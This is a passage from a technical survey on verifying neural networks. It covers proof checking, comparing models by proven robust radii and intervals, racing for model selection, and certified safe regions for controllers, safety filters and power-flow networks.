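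*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) presents a checker that goes through such a tree without division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If the verifier reported "safe" because of a numerical error, the sums at some branch fail to give a contradiction and the checker warns the user. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ with ordinary floating-point numbers, so its own correctness was open to doubt. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) reimplements it in Imandra, a language and proof tool that made it possible to prove the underlying mathematics, including the Farkas lemma.

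The drawback is that a proof can be very large, since it may need a branch for each of an enormous number of cases. A method that always produced short proofs of safety would show that NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt. Writing proofs also takes a lot of memory and forces verifiers to turn off some of their optimizations, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unneeded steps from proofs. Its best method made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Few verifiers produce proofs so far, and the competition's organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

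These proofs treat the network as a mathematical formula, so they may not hold for the deployed program. George and colleagues address part of this problem with TorchLean, a framework in the proof assistant Lean. The user defines a network once and uses the same definition to run it, compute bounds and check certificates from outside verifiers. The definition can be interpreted with exact numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, so the user has to specify which one a proof uses. George and colleagues state that the fast code for graphics processors is unverified, so anyone who runs the network on such a processor still has to trust that code.

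### A checking procedure

For a union of balls or polytopes, every piece needs these checks, since one bad piece is enough to make the claim false.

1. Run the deployed network at the centre, where f should be above 0, and at the adversarial example that set the radius, where f should be 0 or just below.
2. Take the radius from a proven lower bound, never from the best adversarial example found.
3. Compare f between the verified and deployed versions on many inputs, and choose a δ well above the largest difference.
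4. Attack the region from many starting points, especially near its surface. If the attack finds a failure, correct the method that produced the region before shrinking anything.
5. Shrink the region and prove f > δ on it with a complete verifier that uses different code and, if possible, outward rounding.
6. If an error could cause serious harm, obtain a proof and check it with a separate program.
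7. Record the network file, numerical precision, hardware, software versions and batch size, and repeat the checks when any of them changes.

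## Evaluating robustness and choosing between models

Checking the region around one input reveals little about how the network handles other inputs, so comparing two networks requires many inputs and a way to combine the results. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves safe up to a fixed perturbation size ε.

### What a single perturbation size hides

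Suppose two models both classify the same five inputs correctly, with these safe radii:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Model B | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

At ε = 0.02, model A is robust on 80% of inputs and model B on 60%. B does better at 0.011, with 100% to A's 80%, and at 0.03, with 60% to A's 0%. A is ahead only when ε is between 0.015 and 0.021, and B has the larger minimum, median and mean radius. A is still the right choice for a user who knows that no attacker or sensor error can change an input by more than 0.02.

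The ranking of real networks can also change with ε. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared 12 MNIST classifiers that verification researchers often use. At ε = 0.012, a common choice, "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% on training images and "relu_4_1024" had 93%. At ε = 0.04, net had 49% and relu_4_1024 had 66%.

These percentages leave out images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. Of the 100 images, net classified 99 correctly and relu_4_1024 classified 93. If misclassified images count as failures, net's lead at 0.012 grows from 7 points to about 12, and relu_4_1024's lead at 0.04 shrinks from 17 points to about 13. Researchers use both conventions, so anyone reporting robust accuracy should say which one they used.

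Attack-based rankings, which are available for much larger networks, are just as unstable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked published defences at several perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places when the Euclidean limit changed. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places when the maximum-norm limit changed.

Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that doesn't depend on a single perturbation size ε. They plot each model's robust accuracy against ε and take the highest accuracy at each ε as an upper limit. They then rank models by the area between their curves and this limit. In the example, B's curve is the highest everywhere except between 0.015 and 0.021, where A's is 20 points higher. B therefore falls short by an area of 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.0012, and A by 0.0286.

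B scores much higher on this measure, which suits a user who has no idea how large the perturbations will be. The measure gives every perturbation size equal weight, so the area under each curve is the model's mean safe radius, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. B's three large radii therefore decide the result, but a user who only has to withstand changes of up to 0.02 gains no more from a radius of 0.08 than from one of 0.02.

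An average over all inputs can also hide a class on which the network is less robust. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the safe radii of MNIST classifiers class by class and found significant differences in most cases.

### Measuring every radius

Finding the safe radius of every test input and reporting the whole distribution removes the need to choose ε in advance. Bosman and colleagues did this for the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of MNIST. After excluding misclassified images, they had 2,301 network-image pairs.

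For each pair, they ran a binary search with a complete verifier over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. Some queries take seconds and others reach the one-hour limit, so they tested several radii in parallel. A proof at the larger of two radii makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and a counterexample at the smaller radius settles the larger one. These are the average costs per pair on the training images:

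| Radii tested at once | Queries | Processor time (hours) | Waiting time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

An ordinary binary search over 200 radii needs at most eight queries if every query gets an answer. The searches here needed more because a query that times out or runs out of memory forces the search to try other radii. Testing 16 radii at once was slower than testing eight, since each query had less memory. All five settings found the same radii. Testing two at a time took the fewest queries, and at that setting the 2,301 searches used 8,132 processor hours, or about 11 months on a single core.

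In 61 of the searches, failed queries left a gap between the largest proven radius and the smallest radius with a known counterexample. Bosman and colleagues recorded the proven radius in these cases, so their distributions can understate a network's robustness but not overstate it.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no evidence against a log-normal distribution of the radii, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a modest number of images could therefore be enough to estimate a network's robustness. This is plausible for the middle of the distribution. But a test on fewer than 100 images can miss quite large departures from the curve, and when they took 400 further images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large samples of rounded values, but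 the larger samples may instead have revealed real departures.

The fitted curve seems least reliable for the weakest inputs. One of the networks had a mean radius of 0.072 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. Under a log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, the probability of a radius below 0.005 is about one in seven million, yet the smallest radius among the 95 images was 0.003. Measuring the worst cases is therefore safer than extrapolating them from a fitted curve.

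Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images, and concluded that the training images are enough to assess a network. But with samples of this size, their test could detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more in robust accuracy. The mean radius was smaller on the test images for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. All the networks were tested on the same images, so these images may simply have been harder, but the pattern is still a reason to use images that the network did not train on.

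An image's radius in one network was only moderately correlated with its radius in another. The average rank correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and for individual pairs of networks on test images it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. An image that is easy to attack in one network may therefore be fairly safe in another. If some inputs, such as stop signs, matter more than others, a user should compare the models directly on those inputs.

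Because of this correlation, testing both models on the same images also gives a more precise comparison. If the ordinary correlation between two models' radii is 0.39, the variance of the difference between their means is 39% lower than with separate samples. Separate samples would need about 64% more images to reach the same precision.

### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made during training, changes these distributions a great deal. Bosman and colleagues retrained the networks with the highest and lowest median radii in two ways. FGSM training creates each adversarial example in a single large step, and PGD training uses many smaller ones. The results on test images were:

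| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mean proven radius | Searches with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | standard | 94.1% | 0.073 | 19% |
| | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 | 36% |
| | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 31% |
| nn | standard | 75.7% | 0.031 | 5% |
| | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 | 31% |
| | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 35% |

For relu_4_1024, PGD training gives the largest radii but lowers accuracy by 16 points. The mean radius doesn't reflect this drop because it covers only correctly classified images. In the sample of 100 test images, the FGSM version classified all of them correctly and the PGD version classified 77 correctly. If misclassified images are counted as 0, both versions have a mean radius of 0.223.

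Despite this tie, the FGSM version is the better choice for most users, because the PGD version misclassifies more than one in five ordinary images. The PGD version's extra radius may also be worth little, since at changes of 0.3 per pixel, Tramèr and colleagues' program could already change the digit that people saw in about a fifth of MNIST images.

Adversarial training also made the networks much harder to verify. For nn, the number of queries that timed out rose by a factor of 69 with FGSM and 59 with PGD. Larger networks were even harder to verify. On two convolutional traffic-sign classifiers, at least 85% of searches ended with a gap regardless of the training method, and for some CIFAR-10 networks the verifier could not resolve any queries on more than half of the images. Precise distributions of safe radii are therefore available mainly for small MNIST networks.

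### Racing

A user who only wants the best of many networks doesn't need to know every radius. In *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) fix one ε and look for the network with the highest robust accuracy. Their method verifies all the candidates on one image, drops every network with fewer proofs than the leader, and repeats this with the next image until it has used every image.

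With images in random order, such a race can easily pick the worse network. Suppose one network is safe on 90 of 100 images and another on 80. Only the better network is safe on 18 of the images, and only the worse one is safe on eight others. The first of these 26 images to come up decides the race, so the worse network wins 31% of the time.

König and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each network first on the images where it is most likely to fail. They sort the images separately for each network by the difference between its highest and second-highest class scores, smallest first. If this put all of each network's failures first, the better network would fail on its first 10 images and the worse one on its first 20. On the eleventh image, only the better network would succeed, so the race would correctly choose it. The score difference is only a rough guide to the safe radius, but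 images with adversarial examples tended to have smaller differences.

The comparison covered 31 MNIST networks at ε = 0.04 and 27 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.008, with 100 test images for each network. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the running times:

| Networks | Verifying everything (hours) | Racing with sorted images (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
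| 31 MNIST | 1,380.93 | 12.83 | 108 times |
| 27 CIFAR-10 | 558.44 | 13.18 | 42 times |

König measures a choice by its regret, the robust accuracy of the best network minus that of the chosen one. Racing with sorted images had a regret of 0 on both sets. On CIFAR-10, racing with images in random order never selected the best network. König also tried F-Race, an older method that drops a network only when a statistical test finds it significantly worse. F-Race was slower because it needed more images to drop a network.

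The speed-ups are impressive, but these sets of networks were probably easier to race than most. Some of the MNIST networks were safe on all 100 images, so no other network could beat them. Another 12 MNIST networks and 15 CIFAR-10 networks were not proved safe on any image, so they were eliminated as soon as another network succeeded. An attack might have removed most of these without any verification. Several versions of one good network would be harder to separate.

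The race also compares the models at only one ε. In the example with five inputs, a race at 0.02 would choose A and a race at 0.03 would choose B. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another way to save time, verifying similar inputs together. This method still determines whether each input is robust, so it gives a complete robust accuracy for each model.

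### When the score depends on the verifier

Proven robust accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the competition benchmark that rewrites a network without changing what it computes, both versions have the same safe radii, but the verifier may time out more often on the rewritten one, which would lower its proven robust accuracy.

Maleki and colleagues note that a network trained with one kind of bound can also score badly when a verifier uses another kind. For example, two verifiers each proved at most 22% of images safe on the MNIST network, because neither used the bounds the network was trained with. Together they proved 36%. Another network with a proven 30% would have looked better under either verifier alone, although it might have been worse.

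König's race counts an unanswered query as a failure, and so does the usual definition of robust accuracy. Suppose a verifier returns these results on 100 images:

| | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Model D | 55 | 15 | 30 |

If undecided images count as failures, C scores 60% and D scores 55%. But C could be safe on at most 62 images, and D on as many as 85. Leaving out the undecided images gives C 61% and D 79%, which is no better justified because it assumes that undecided images resemble the others. Bosman and colleagues found that queries tend to fail close to the point where safety ends. Each model's score should be reported as an interval, here 60% to 62% for C and 55% to 85% for D. These intervals overlap, so the comparison is undecided.

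Bosman and colleagues' results for convolutional MNIST networks show how much this can matter. The table lists the mean proven radius on test images and the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example found, calculated by adding the average gap to the mean proven radius. DiffAI is a training method that uses provable bounds.

| Network | Training | Mean proven radius | Mean distance of nearest failure found |
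|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall | standard | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| | DiffAI | 0.149 | 0.155 |
| | PGD | 0.159 | 0.196 |
| convMedG | standard | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| | PGD, changes up to 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.186 |
| | PGD, changes up to 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.324 |

On convSmall, the DiffAI-trained network's mean proven radius is nearly as large as the PGD-trained network's. But DiffAI training made the network easier to verify, so the interval for its true mean is narrow, while the PGD-trained network's true mean could be up to 0.037 above its proven one. Among the convMedG networks, the one trained for changes of 0.3 is clearly the most robust, because its mean proven radius is above the upper end of both other intervals. The other two can't be ranked. These means also cover slightly different sets of images, because each network misclassifies different ones and verification was entirely inconclusive for some,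 including 16 for the network trained for changes of 0.1.

The proven share is the right measure when a regulator or a safety case requires proof. An undecided input is then as useless as an unsafe one, so a network that is easy to verify has a real advantage. Reporting that advantage as greater robustness would still be a mistake.

### Units, accuracy and volume

For a fair comparison, the radii must also be in the same units. Many networks have a preprocessing step that shifts and rescales the input. If this step divides each pixel value by 0.25, a radius of 0.04 in the network's own units is only 0.01 in the original image. A second network with a radius of 0.02 and no preprocessing is therefore twice as robust. To avoid this mismatch, the verifier should take the original image as input and treat the preprocessing as part of the network.

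Margins measured in output units are also not comparable between networks, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing a single decision. They can still be used to sort one network's images.

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, needs its own threshold. A network that assigns the same label to every input has an unlimited safe radius around each input with that label. On a set with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10% at every ε, which is higher than that of any useful classifier at a large enough ε. If the comparison were restricted to correctly classified inputs, its robust accuracy would be 100%.

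Comparing the volumes of the verified regions instead can be misleading when inputs have many dimensions, because the total depends almost entirely on the largest ball. If the radii of models A and B came from images with 784 pixels, a third model with four radii of 0.001 and one of 0.081 would have about 17,000 times B's total volume, despite having almost no protection around four of the five images.

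Chehade and colleagues state that identifying large verifiable regions is crucial for model selection, but they do not select a model in their experiments. They trained five power-flow networks independently and said they would report a range of radii, which would have allowed a small comparison of models, but their results table gives only one radius for each norm. None of the other studies here selects a model by the volume of its safe region either, so the claim is still untested. The evidence supports the narrower claim that proven radii around many inputs can help to choose between small classifiers.

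Volume makes more sense for a controller with a few inputs and a domain set by engineering limits. In the two-neuron example, the verified rectangles prove that at least 44% of the domain is safe, and the over-approximation shows that at most 67% is. A second network with 70% of the same domain proved safe would certainly have a larger safe region, but one with 50% might not. Even then, the property must rule out useless networks, and the user should weight the domain by how often each part occurs.

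### A selection procedure

The following procedure compares models on a set of inputs without treating missing proofs as failures.

1. Fix the property, the norm, ε in original units and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy before seeing any results. If the size of the threat is uncertain, fix a range of ε.
2. Choose inputs that none of the models trained on, with enough from each important class, and use the same ones for every model.
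3. Attack every model with the same methods and the same effort, and count misclassified inputs as failures.
4. Run the same verifiers on the remaining inputs with the same time limit. Using several helps, because a valid proof from any one of them is enough.
5. Give each model an interval. The lower end is the share of inputs proved safe, and the upper end is the share with no known failure.
6. Call one model better on these inputs only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of its rival's. For a range of ε, this has to hold at every ε in the range.
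7. To claim that it is better on future inputs too, test whether the difference could be due to the choice of inputs. Count undecided inputs as failures for the leader and as safe for the rival.
8. In all other cases, call the result a tie.

Step 7 can use McNemar's test, which looks only at inputs on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each would succeed on about half of these. Suppose that, on 100 inputs, the leader's interval is 70% to 78% and the rival's is 55% to 61%. The leader then succeeds on at least nine more of these inputs than the rival. Suppose also that, with undecided inputs counted against the leader, only the leader succeeds on 19 inputs and only the rival succeeds on 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the leader would do better on future inputs.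 With 400 inputs and the same proportions, the split would be 76 to 40, and the probability would fall to about 0.1%.

The next step depends on the kind of tie. If the intervals overlap, the user needs more time or a better verifier for the undecided inputs. If the intervals are separate but the test is inconclusive, the user needs more inputs. When neither is practical, clean accuracy or running cost is a reasonable way to decide.

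When there are many candidates, a more cautious race drops a network only when it can no longer catch up with the leader. For example, if the leader has been proved robust on 70 of 100 images and an attack has found failures of a rival on 35, the rival can reach at most 65 and is dropped. This saves less time than König's rule, but it can't discard the network that is best on the chosen inputs. With dozens of candidates, the winner's lead may still be partly due to luck, so the user should compare the top two or three again on new inputs.

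### Models too large to verify

Most image classifiers in use are too large for complete verification, so researchers use attacks to compare their robustness. AutoAttack, a common standard, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks at a single ε. Scionis and colleagues instead use attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation of each input, which gives results for every ε at once. They run a large pool of these attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each input.

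This gives a reference for judging an attack that takes less compute. Suppose the pool finds the distances of model A in the first table, and a single attack finds 0.010, 0.025, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.024. The pool's curve reaches 0 at ε = 0.024. Up to that point, the area under the curve is 0.020 for the pool and 0.0208 for the single attack. An attack that needed no perturbation would remove the whole area of 0.024. The pool removes 0.004 of it and the single attack removes 0.0032, so the single attack's score is 0.0032 / 0.004 = 0.8.

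Scionis and colleagues use these scores to build small combinations of attacks. Starting with an empty combination, they repeatedly make the change that improves the average score most per extra run of the network. They tested the combinations on 13 defences they had not used to build them. In the Euclidean norm, a combination limited to 4,000 runs per input matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 runs. In the maximum norm, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

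A score of 1 means only that an attack did as well as the best attacks in the pool. Those attacks may all miss the same failures, and Maleki and colleagues note that attacks tailored to a particular defence often defeat it. A model can therefore rank first because it is hard to attack by standard methods, much as an easily verified model can lead a ranking based on proofs. Before trusting the ranking, a user should design an attack specifically for the top model.

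Attacks alone cannot show that one model is more robust than another, because they give only an upper bound on each model's robust accuracy. The comparison also needs a proof, but only for the more robust model. If a small network is provably safe on 60% of the inputs, and attacks on a much larger network fail on only 45% of them, the small network is more robust on those inputs, however hard the larger one is to verify.

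When the large model is preferred, randomized smoothing can give a high-confidence lower bound on its robustness, provided the user deploys the smoothed version. Another option is a statistical lower bound on an average over random perturbations, like the one in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025). This works for comparing models under random disturbances, but an attacker can still find the rare failures that such an average allows.

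## Using verified regions in control and at run time

After choosing the more robust of two networks, a designer still needs to know where it can be trusted. This matters most for a controller, which reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and picks an action many times a second. With a verified region, the designer can let the network act while the state is inside the region and have a simpler fallback controller take over before the state leaves.

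Chehade and colleagues give control as one motivation for LEVIS and mention networks that control electric inverters, but they report no test in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input.

### Why one safe step is not enough

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which must stay between −3 and 3. At each step,

x(next) = 1.5·x + u,

and the controller sets u to −x, clipped to between −1 and 1. This controller is a small network, since u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

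When x is above 1, u is −1 and the next state is 1.5·x − 1. This is at most 3 if x is at most 8/3, or about 2.67, and negative states behave the same way. A verifier that checks only one step will therefore certify every state with |x| up to 8/3 as safe. But from 2.5 the state goes to 2.75 and then to 3.125, which exceeds the limit of 3.

When x is above 1, each step multiplies the distance between x and 2 by 1.5. A state above 2 therefore grows until it exceeds the limit, while a state below 2 falls until it is under 1 and then halves at every step. Only states with |x| up to 2 stay safe forever. A better controller couldn't enlarge this set, because u = −1 is the strongest correction available.

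A set is invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. A one-step query is enough to prove this for all future steps. From any state in the set |x| ≤ 1.9, the next state is at most 1.85 from 0, so it is still in the set and the same bound applies to the following step.

Finding such a set takes more work. Backward reachability starts with a set of states, finds all the states that lead into it one step earlier, and repeats. Each round computes a preimage under the controller and the system combined. Starting from |x| ≤ 3, the bound on |x| after k rounds is 2 + (2/3)ᵏ, which gives 2.67, 2.44, 2.30 and so on. The set found after k rounds guarantees safety for only k steps, and the bounds approach 2 without reaching it. The designer can stop after some rounds and test a slightly smaller set, such as |x| ≤ 1.9, for invariance.

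According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm computes these backward sets directly. The paper describes a two-stage approximation. An optimizer first finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system can reach the target, which gives a box around the backward set. A second search looks for the largest part of that box from which every next state provably lands in the target.

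Whether to over-approximate or under-approximate a set of states depends on the property being verified, especially when disturbances can change the system's path. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target from states that must. To avoid a collision, the designer has to rule out every state that may lead to one, so an over-approximation of those states is safe. Guaranteeing that the system reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the states that must reach it.

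Everett notes that feedback also makes proofs harder, because any looseness in the bounds on one output carries over into the next input. In the example, interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so starting from |x| ≤ 1.9, it bounds the size of the next state by 1.5 × 1.9 + 1 = 3.85 and the one after that by 6.78, although the real state never gets beyond 1.85 after the start.

### Working backwards from an obstacle

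Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP, their method for enclosing a preimage in a polytope, on backward reachability. The first system was a double integrator, a standard model of an object whose controller sets its acceleration. They enclosed the states from which the controller would steer the object into an obstacle one to ten steps later. For ten steps, they chained ten copies of the controller and the motion model into one 21-layer network.

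INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method, took 43 seconds and returned an enclosure about 4,000 times too large. An object outside the enclosures for all ten steps will avoid the obstacle for ten steps, but there is no guarantee for the eleventh.

The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so passing through those positions at a higher speed doesn't count as a collision. This is fine for comparing methods, but a model of a real obstacle would have to cover every velocity.

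The second system was a quadrotor with six state variables. INVPROP took 214 seconds, and ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds with the target split into 15,625 parts. Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP's box was 257 times smaller, but the volumes in their table, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,570. INVPROP was clearly tighter by either figure. Both systems had linear motion models, so the controller was the only nonlinear part.

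### Hamilton–Jacobi certificates

For safety without a time limit, the designer can train a second network to describe an invariant set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a theory that gives each state a value V(x), the worst constraint violation on the best-controlled path from that state. Computing V on a grid becomes infeasible with more than a few state variables, so researchers train a network to approximate it. The approximation is a valid certificate if two conditions hold for every state with V(x) ≤ 0:

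- The state satisfies the safety limits.
- V is also at most 0 at the next state.

In the example, V(x) = |x| − 2 meets both conditions, while V(x) = |x| − 2.5 meets the first but not the second.

Training has to remove every violation of these conditions. Gradient-based attacks, the usual way to find violations, return only isolated points. Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, much as RF-ProVe does, to find boxes that together cover most of the violations. They draw new states from these boxes, keep the ones that violate a condition, and retrain V on them. When the search finds no more violations, they use a mixed-integer solver to try to prove both conditions over the whole domain.

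The experiments compared the method with attack-based training on five systems, using three random starts for each. The table gives the total time and the share of truly safe states that the certificate covers, based on 100-step simulations.

| System | State variables | Covered, attack | Covered, regions | Time, attack (s) | Time, regions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
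| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The method was faster on every system. Its certified region was slightly smaller for the pole on a cart, and the differences in region size for the pendulum and the unicycle are within the variation between runs, although the abstract claims larger regions on every system. Clement and colleagues say the cart region was smaller because the violations have curved boundaries, which are hard to cover with boxes.

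On the robot arm, training with region search produced a certificate in about 2,100 rounds, whereas training with uniform random sampling produced none in 5,000.

### Switching to a fallback

A safety filter can use a certificate like this to check the actions of any other controller. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If V is at most 0 there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup controller acts instead. The certificate has to be proved for the backup controller, which keeps the system safe when the filter rejects an action.

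Suppose x is 1.5 in the example and the main controller proposes u = 0. The next state would be 2.25, which is within the limit of 3 and even within the one-step region, but no permitted action could then bring the state back into the invariant set. The filter must therefore act before the state leaves that set. It rejects u = 0, and the backup uses u = −1, which leads to 1.25.

Clement and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated racing car with a 0.11-second steering delay and sensing errors. Over five runs with randomly placed obstacles, the main controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. There were no crashes with the filter, which stepped in 58% of the time on average. They also ran the filter on a physical one-tenth-scale car, which got past six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

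The backup controller crashed four times even though the certificate was proved for it, so in those runs the car must have started outside the certified region or behaved differently from the verified model. The model assumes that the free space on either side of the car stays constant, and it leaves out the steering delay. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified region. The proof doesn't cover this braking, which may have prevented some crashes. Even a filter that crashed in 45% of runs would complete five runs without a crash about one time in twenty.

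### Regions of attraction

Designers often want the system to settle at a target state as well as stay within limits. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it does so. In the example, this is every state with |x| below 2. A system that starts at x = 2 stays safe but never settles at 0.

The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. A verifier can prove the decrease on a box, but a step may still leave the box. For example, with V = x1² + x2² and both coordinates between −1 and 1, a step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.2, 0) lowers V from 1.62 to 1.44 but ends outside the box. A state that starts where V is below 1 stays there, because that set lies inside the box, where every step lowers V. This set covers 79% of the box's area.

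Much more can be lost in practice. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions for two systems with two state variables each. For a pendulum, they verified that the Lyapunov function decreases on a box with an area of 576. The best type of network gave a certified region with an average area of 132, or 23% of the box. They then verified the decrease on successive rings around the box without retraining, which raised the certified region's average area to 821.

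In the other task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, a simple quadratic function had an average area of 56, compared with 24 for the best neural network, so a neural Lyapunov function is not always worth the effort. The pendulum was also an easy case, because its motor could produce about eight times the torque that gravity exerts on it.

Some methods lose less of the verified box. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) keeps every point of the Lyapunov region that lies inside the box, but this works only if no step from those points leaves the box. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a binary search for the largest provable region under disturbances, using an attack to reject bad candidates before the verifier runs. Disturbances shrink the region. In the one-variable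 example, allowing a push of up to 0.1 at each step reduces the largest invariant set from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 1.8.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) study the largest systems so far in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They sample training states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarge the training domain to follow paths that converge. Random samples from the whole domain would rarely land in the region, which fills less than 1% of the domain for the pole on a cart. The table shows average volumes and the strongest check each region passed.

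| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | New volume | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 24 | 122 | proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | attack found no failure |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | attack found no failure |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | attack found no failure |
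| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulation |

Only the regions for systems with up to four state variables are verified. The proofs took about 4 seconds with two variables and 21 hours with four. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that a smaller set is invariant, which took 58 hours. For the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated flights all reached the target, but longer attacks could still find states where the Lyapunov function fails to decrease.

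Gains look larger when measured by volume if there are many variables. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the earlier volume, equivalent to stretching it by a factor of about 7 in each of six directions. For the pole on a cart, the factor is about 4 in each direction. These are still large improvements. The earlier methods trained different controllers and worked in discrete time, so the table compares complete methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling.

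### Power systems, where one step can be enough

Backward reachability is unnecessary when a network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. A power-flow network nearly meets this condition, because demand, its input, depends mostly on customers. A region verified for one decision then also applies to each later decision, unless the rules limit how fast generators can change their output.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied verified regions to power systems in 2019. They used a mixed-integer solver to find the largest box around a given grid state in which their classifier's safe-or-unsafe label stays the same. An operator could rely on the network within boxes where its labels are known to be right, and use the conventional calculation elsewhere. On a 14-bus grid, the network took 0.00007 seconds per state, compared with 0.22 seconds for the conventional calculation.

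Setting 80% of the network's weights to 0 and retraining it made the boxes much faster to find. On the 9-bus grid, the average time per box fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3, while accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. On a 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer for the original network in 50 minutes, but found one for the reduced network in 22 seconds.

They also used the solver to improve a network. After they added 1,152 adversarial examples to the training data for the 9-bus grid, test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states with an adversarial example within a 10% change fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

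Later work has moved from finding a safe region to training the network to behave well on the whole domain. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) compute linear bounds on the worst violation of the operating limits over all permitted demands and penalize it during training. They report the first complete verification of every operating limit for large neural networks of this kind, on grids with 57 to 793 buses. The verification proves a bound on each violation, but that bound may be above 0.

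A network's outputs determine what a verifier can check. If the network predicts generator settings, a separate solver has to work out the resulting voltages and line flows, and standard methods can't compute bounds through that solver. Giraud and colleagues therefore also train networks that predict the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give all the other quantities. However, the predicted voltages may imply a slightly different demand from the real one. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid, so a verified plan can still leave some customers short of power.

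### Checking inputs at run time

Checking whether a new input is in a stored region takes very little time. A box with d inputs requires 2d comparisons. Checking a thousand polytopes requires evaluating several thousand inequalities, which a processor can do in well under a millisecond. Each check of the racing car's certificate requires about 1,200 multiplications, plus a prediction of the next state.

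For a property of a single output, such as a generator limit, running the network and checking the output is often enough. A stored region helps when the user needs to know in advance whether the property will hold, wants a margin around the input, or cares about later steps.

Nobody knows the right label at run time, so a classifier's output alone can't show whether it is correct. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed rejecting any input whose safe radius, measured for the network's own answer, is too small. The idea is that misclassified inputs tend to lie near a decision boundary.

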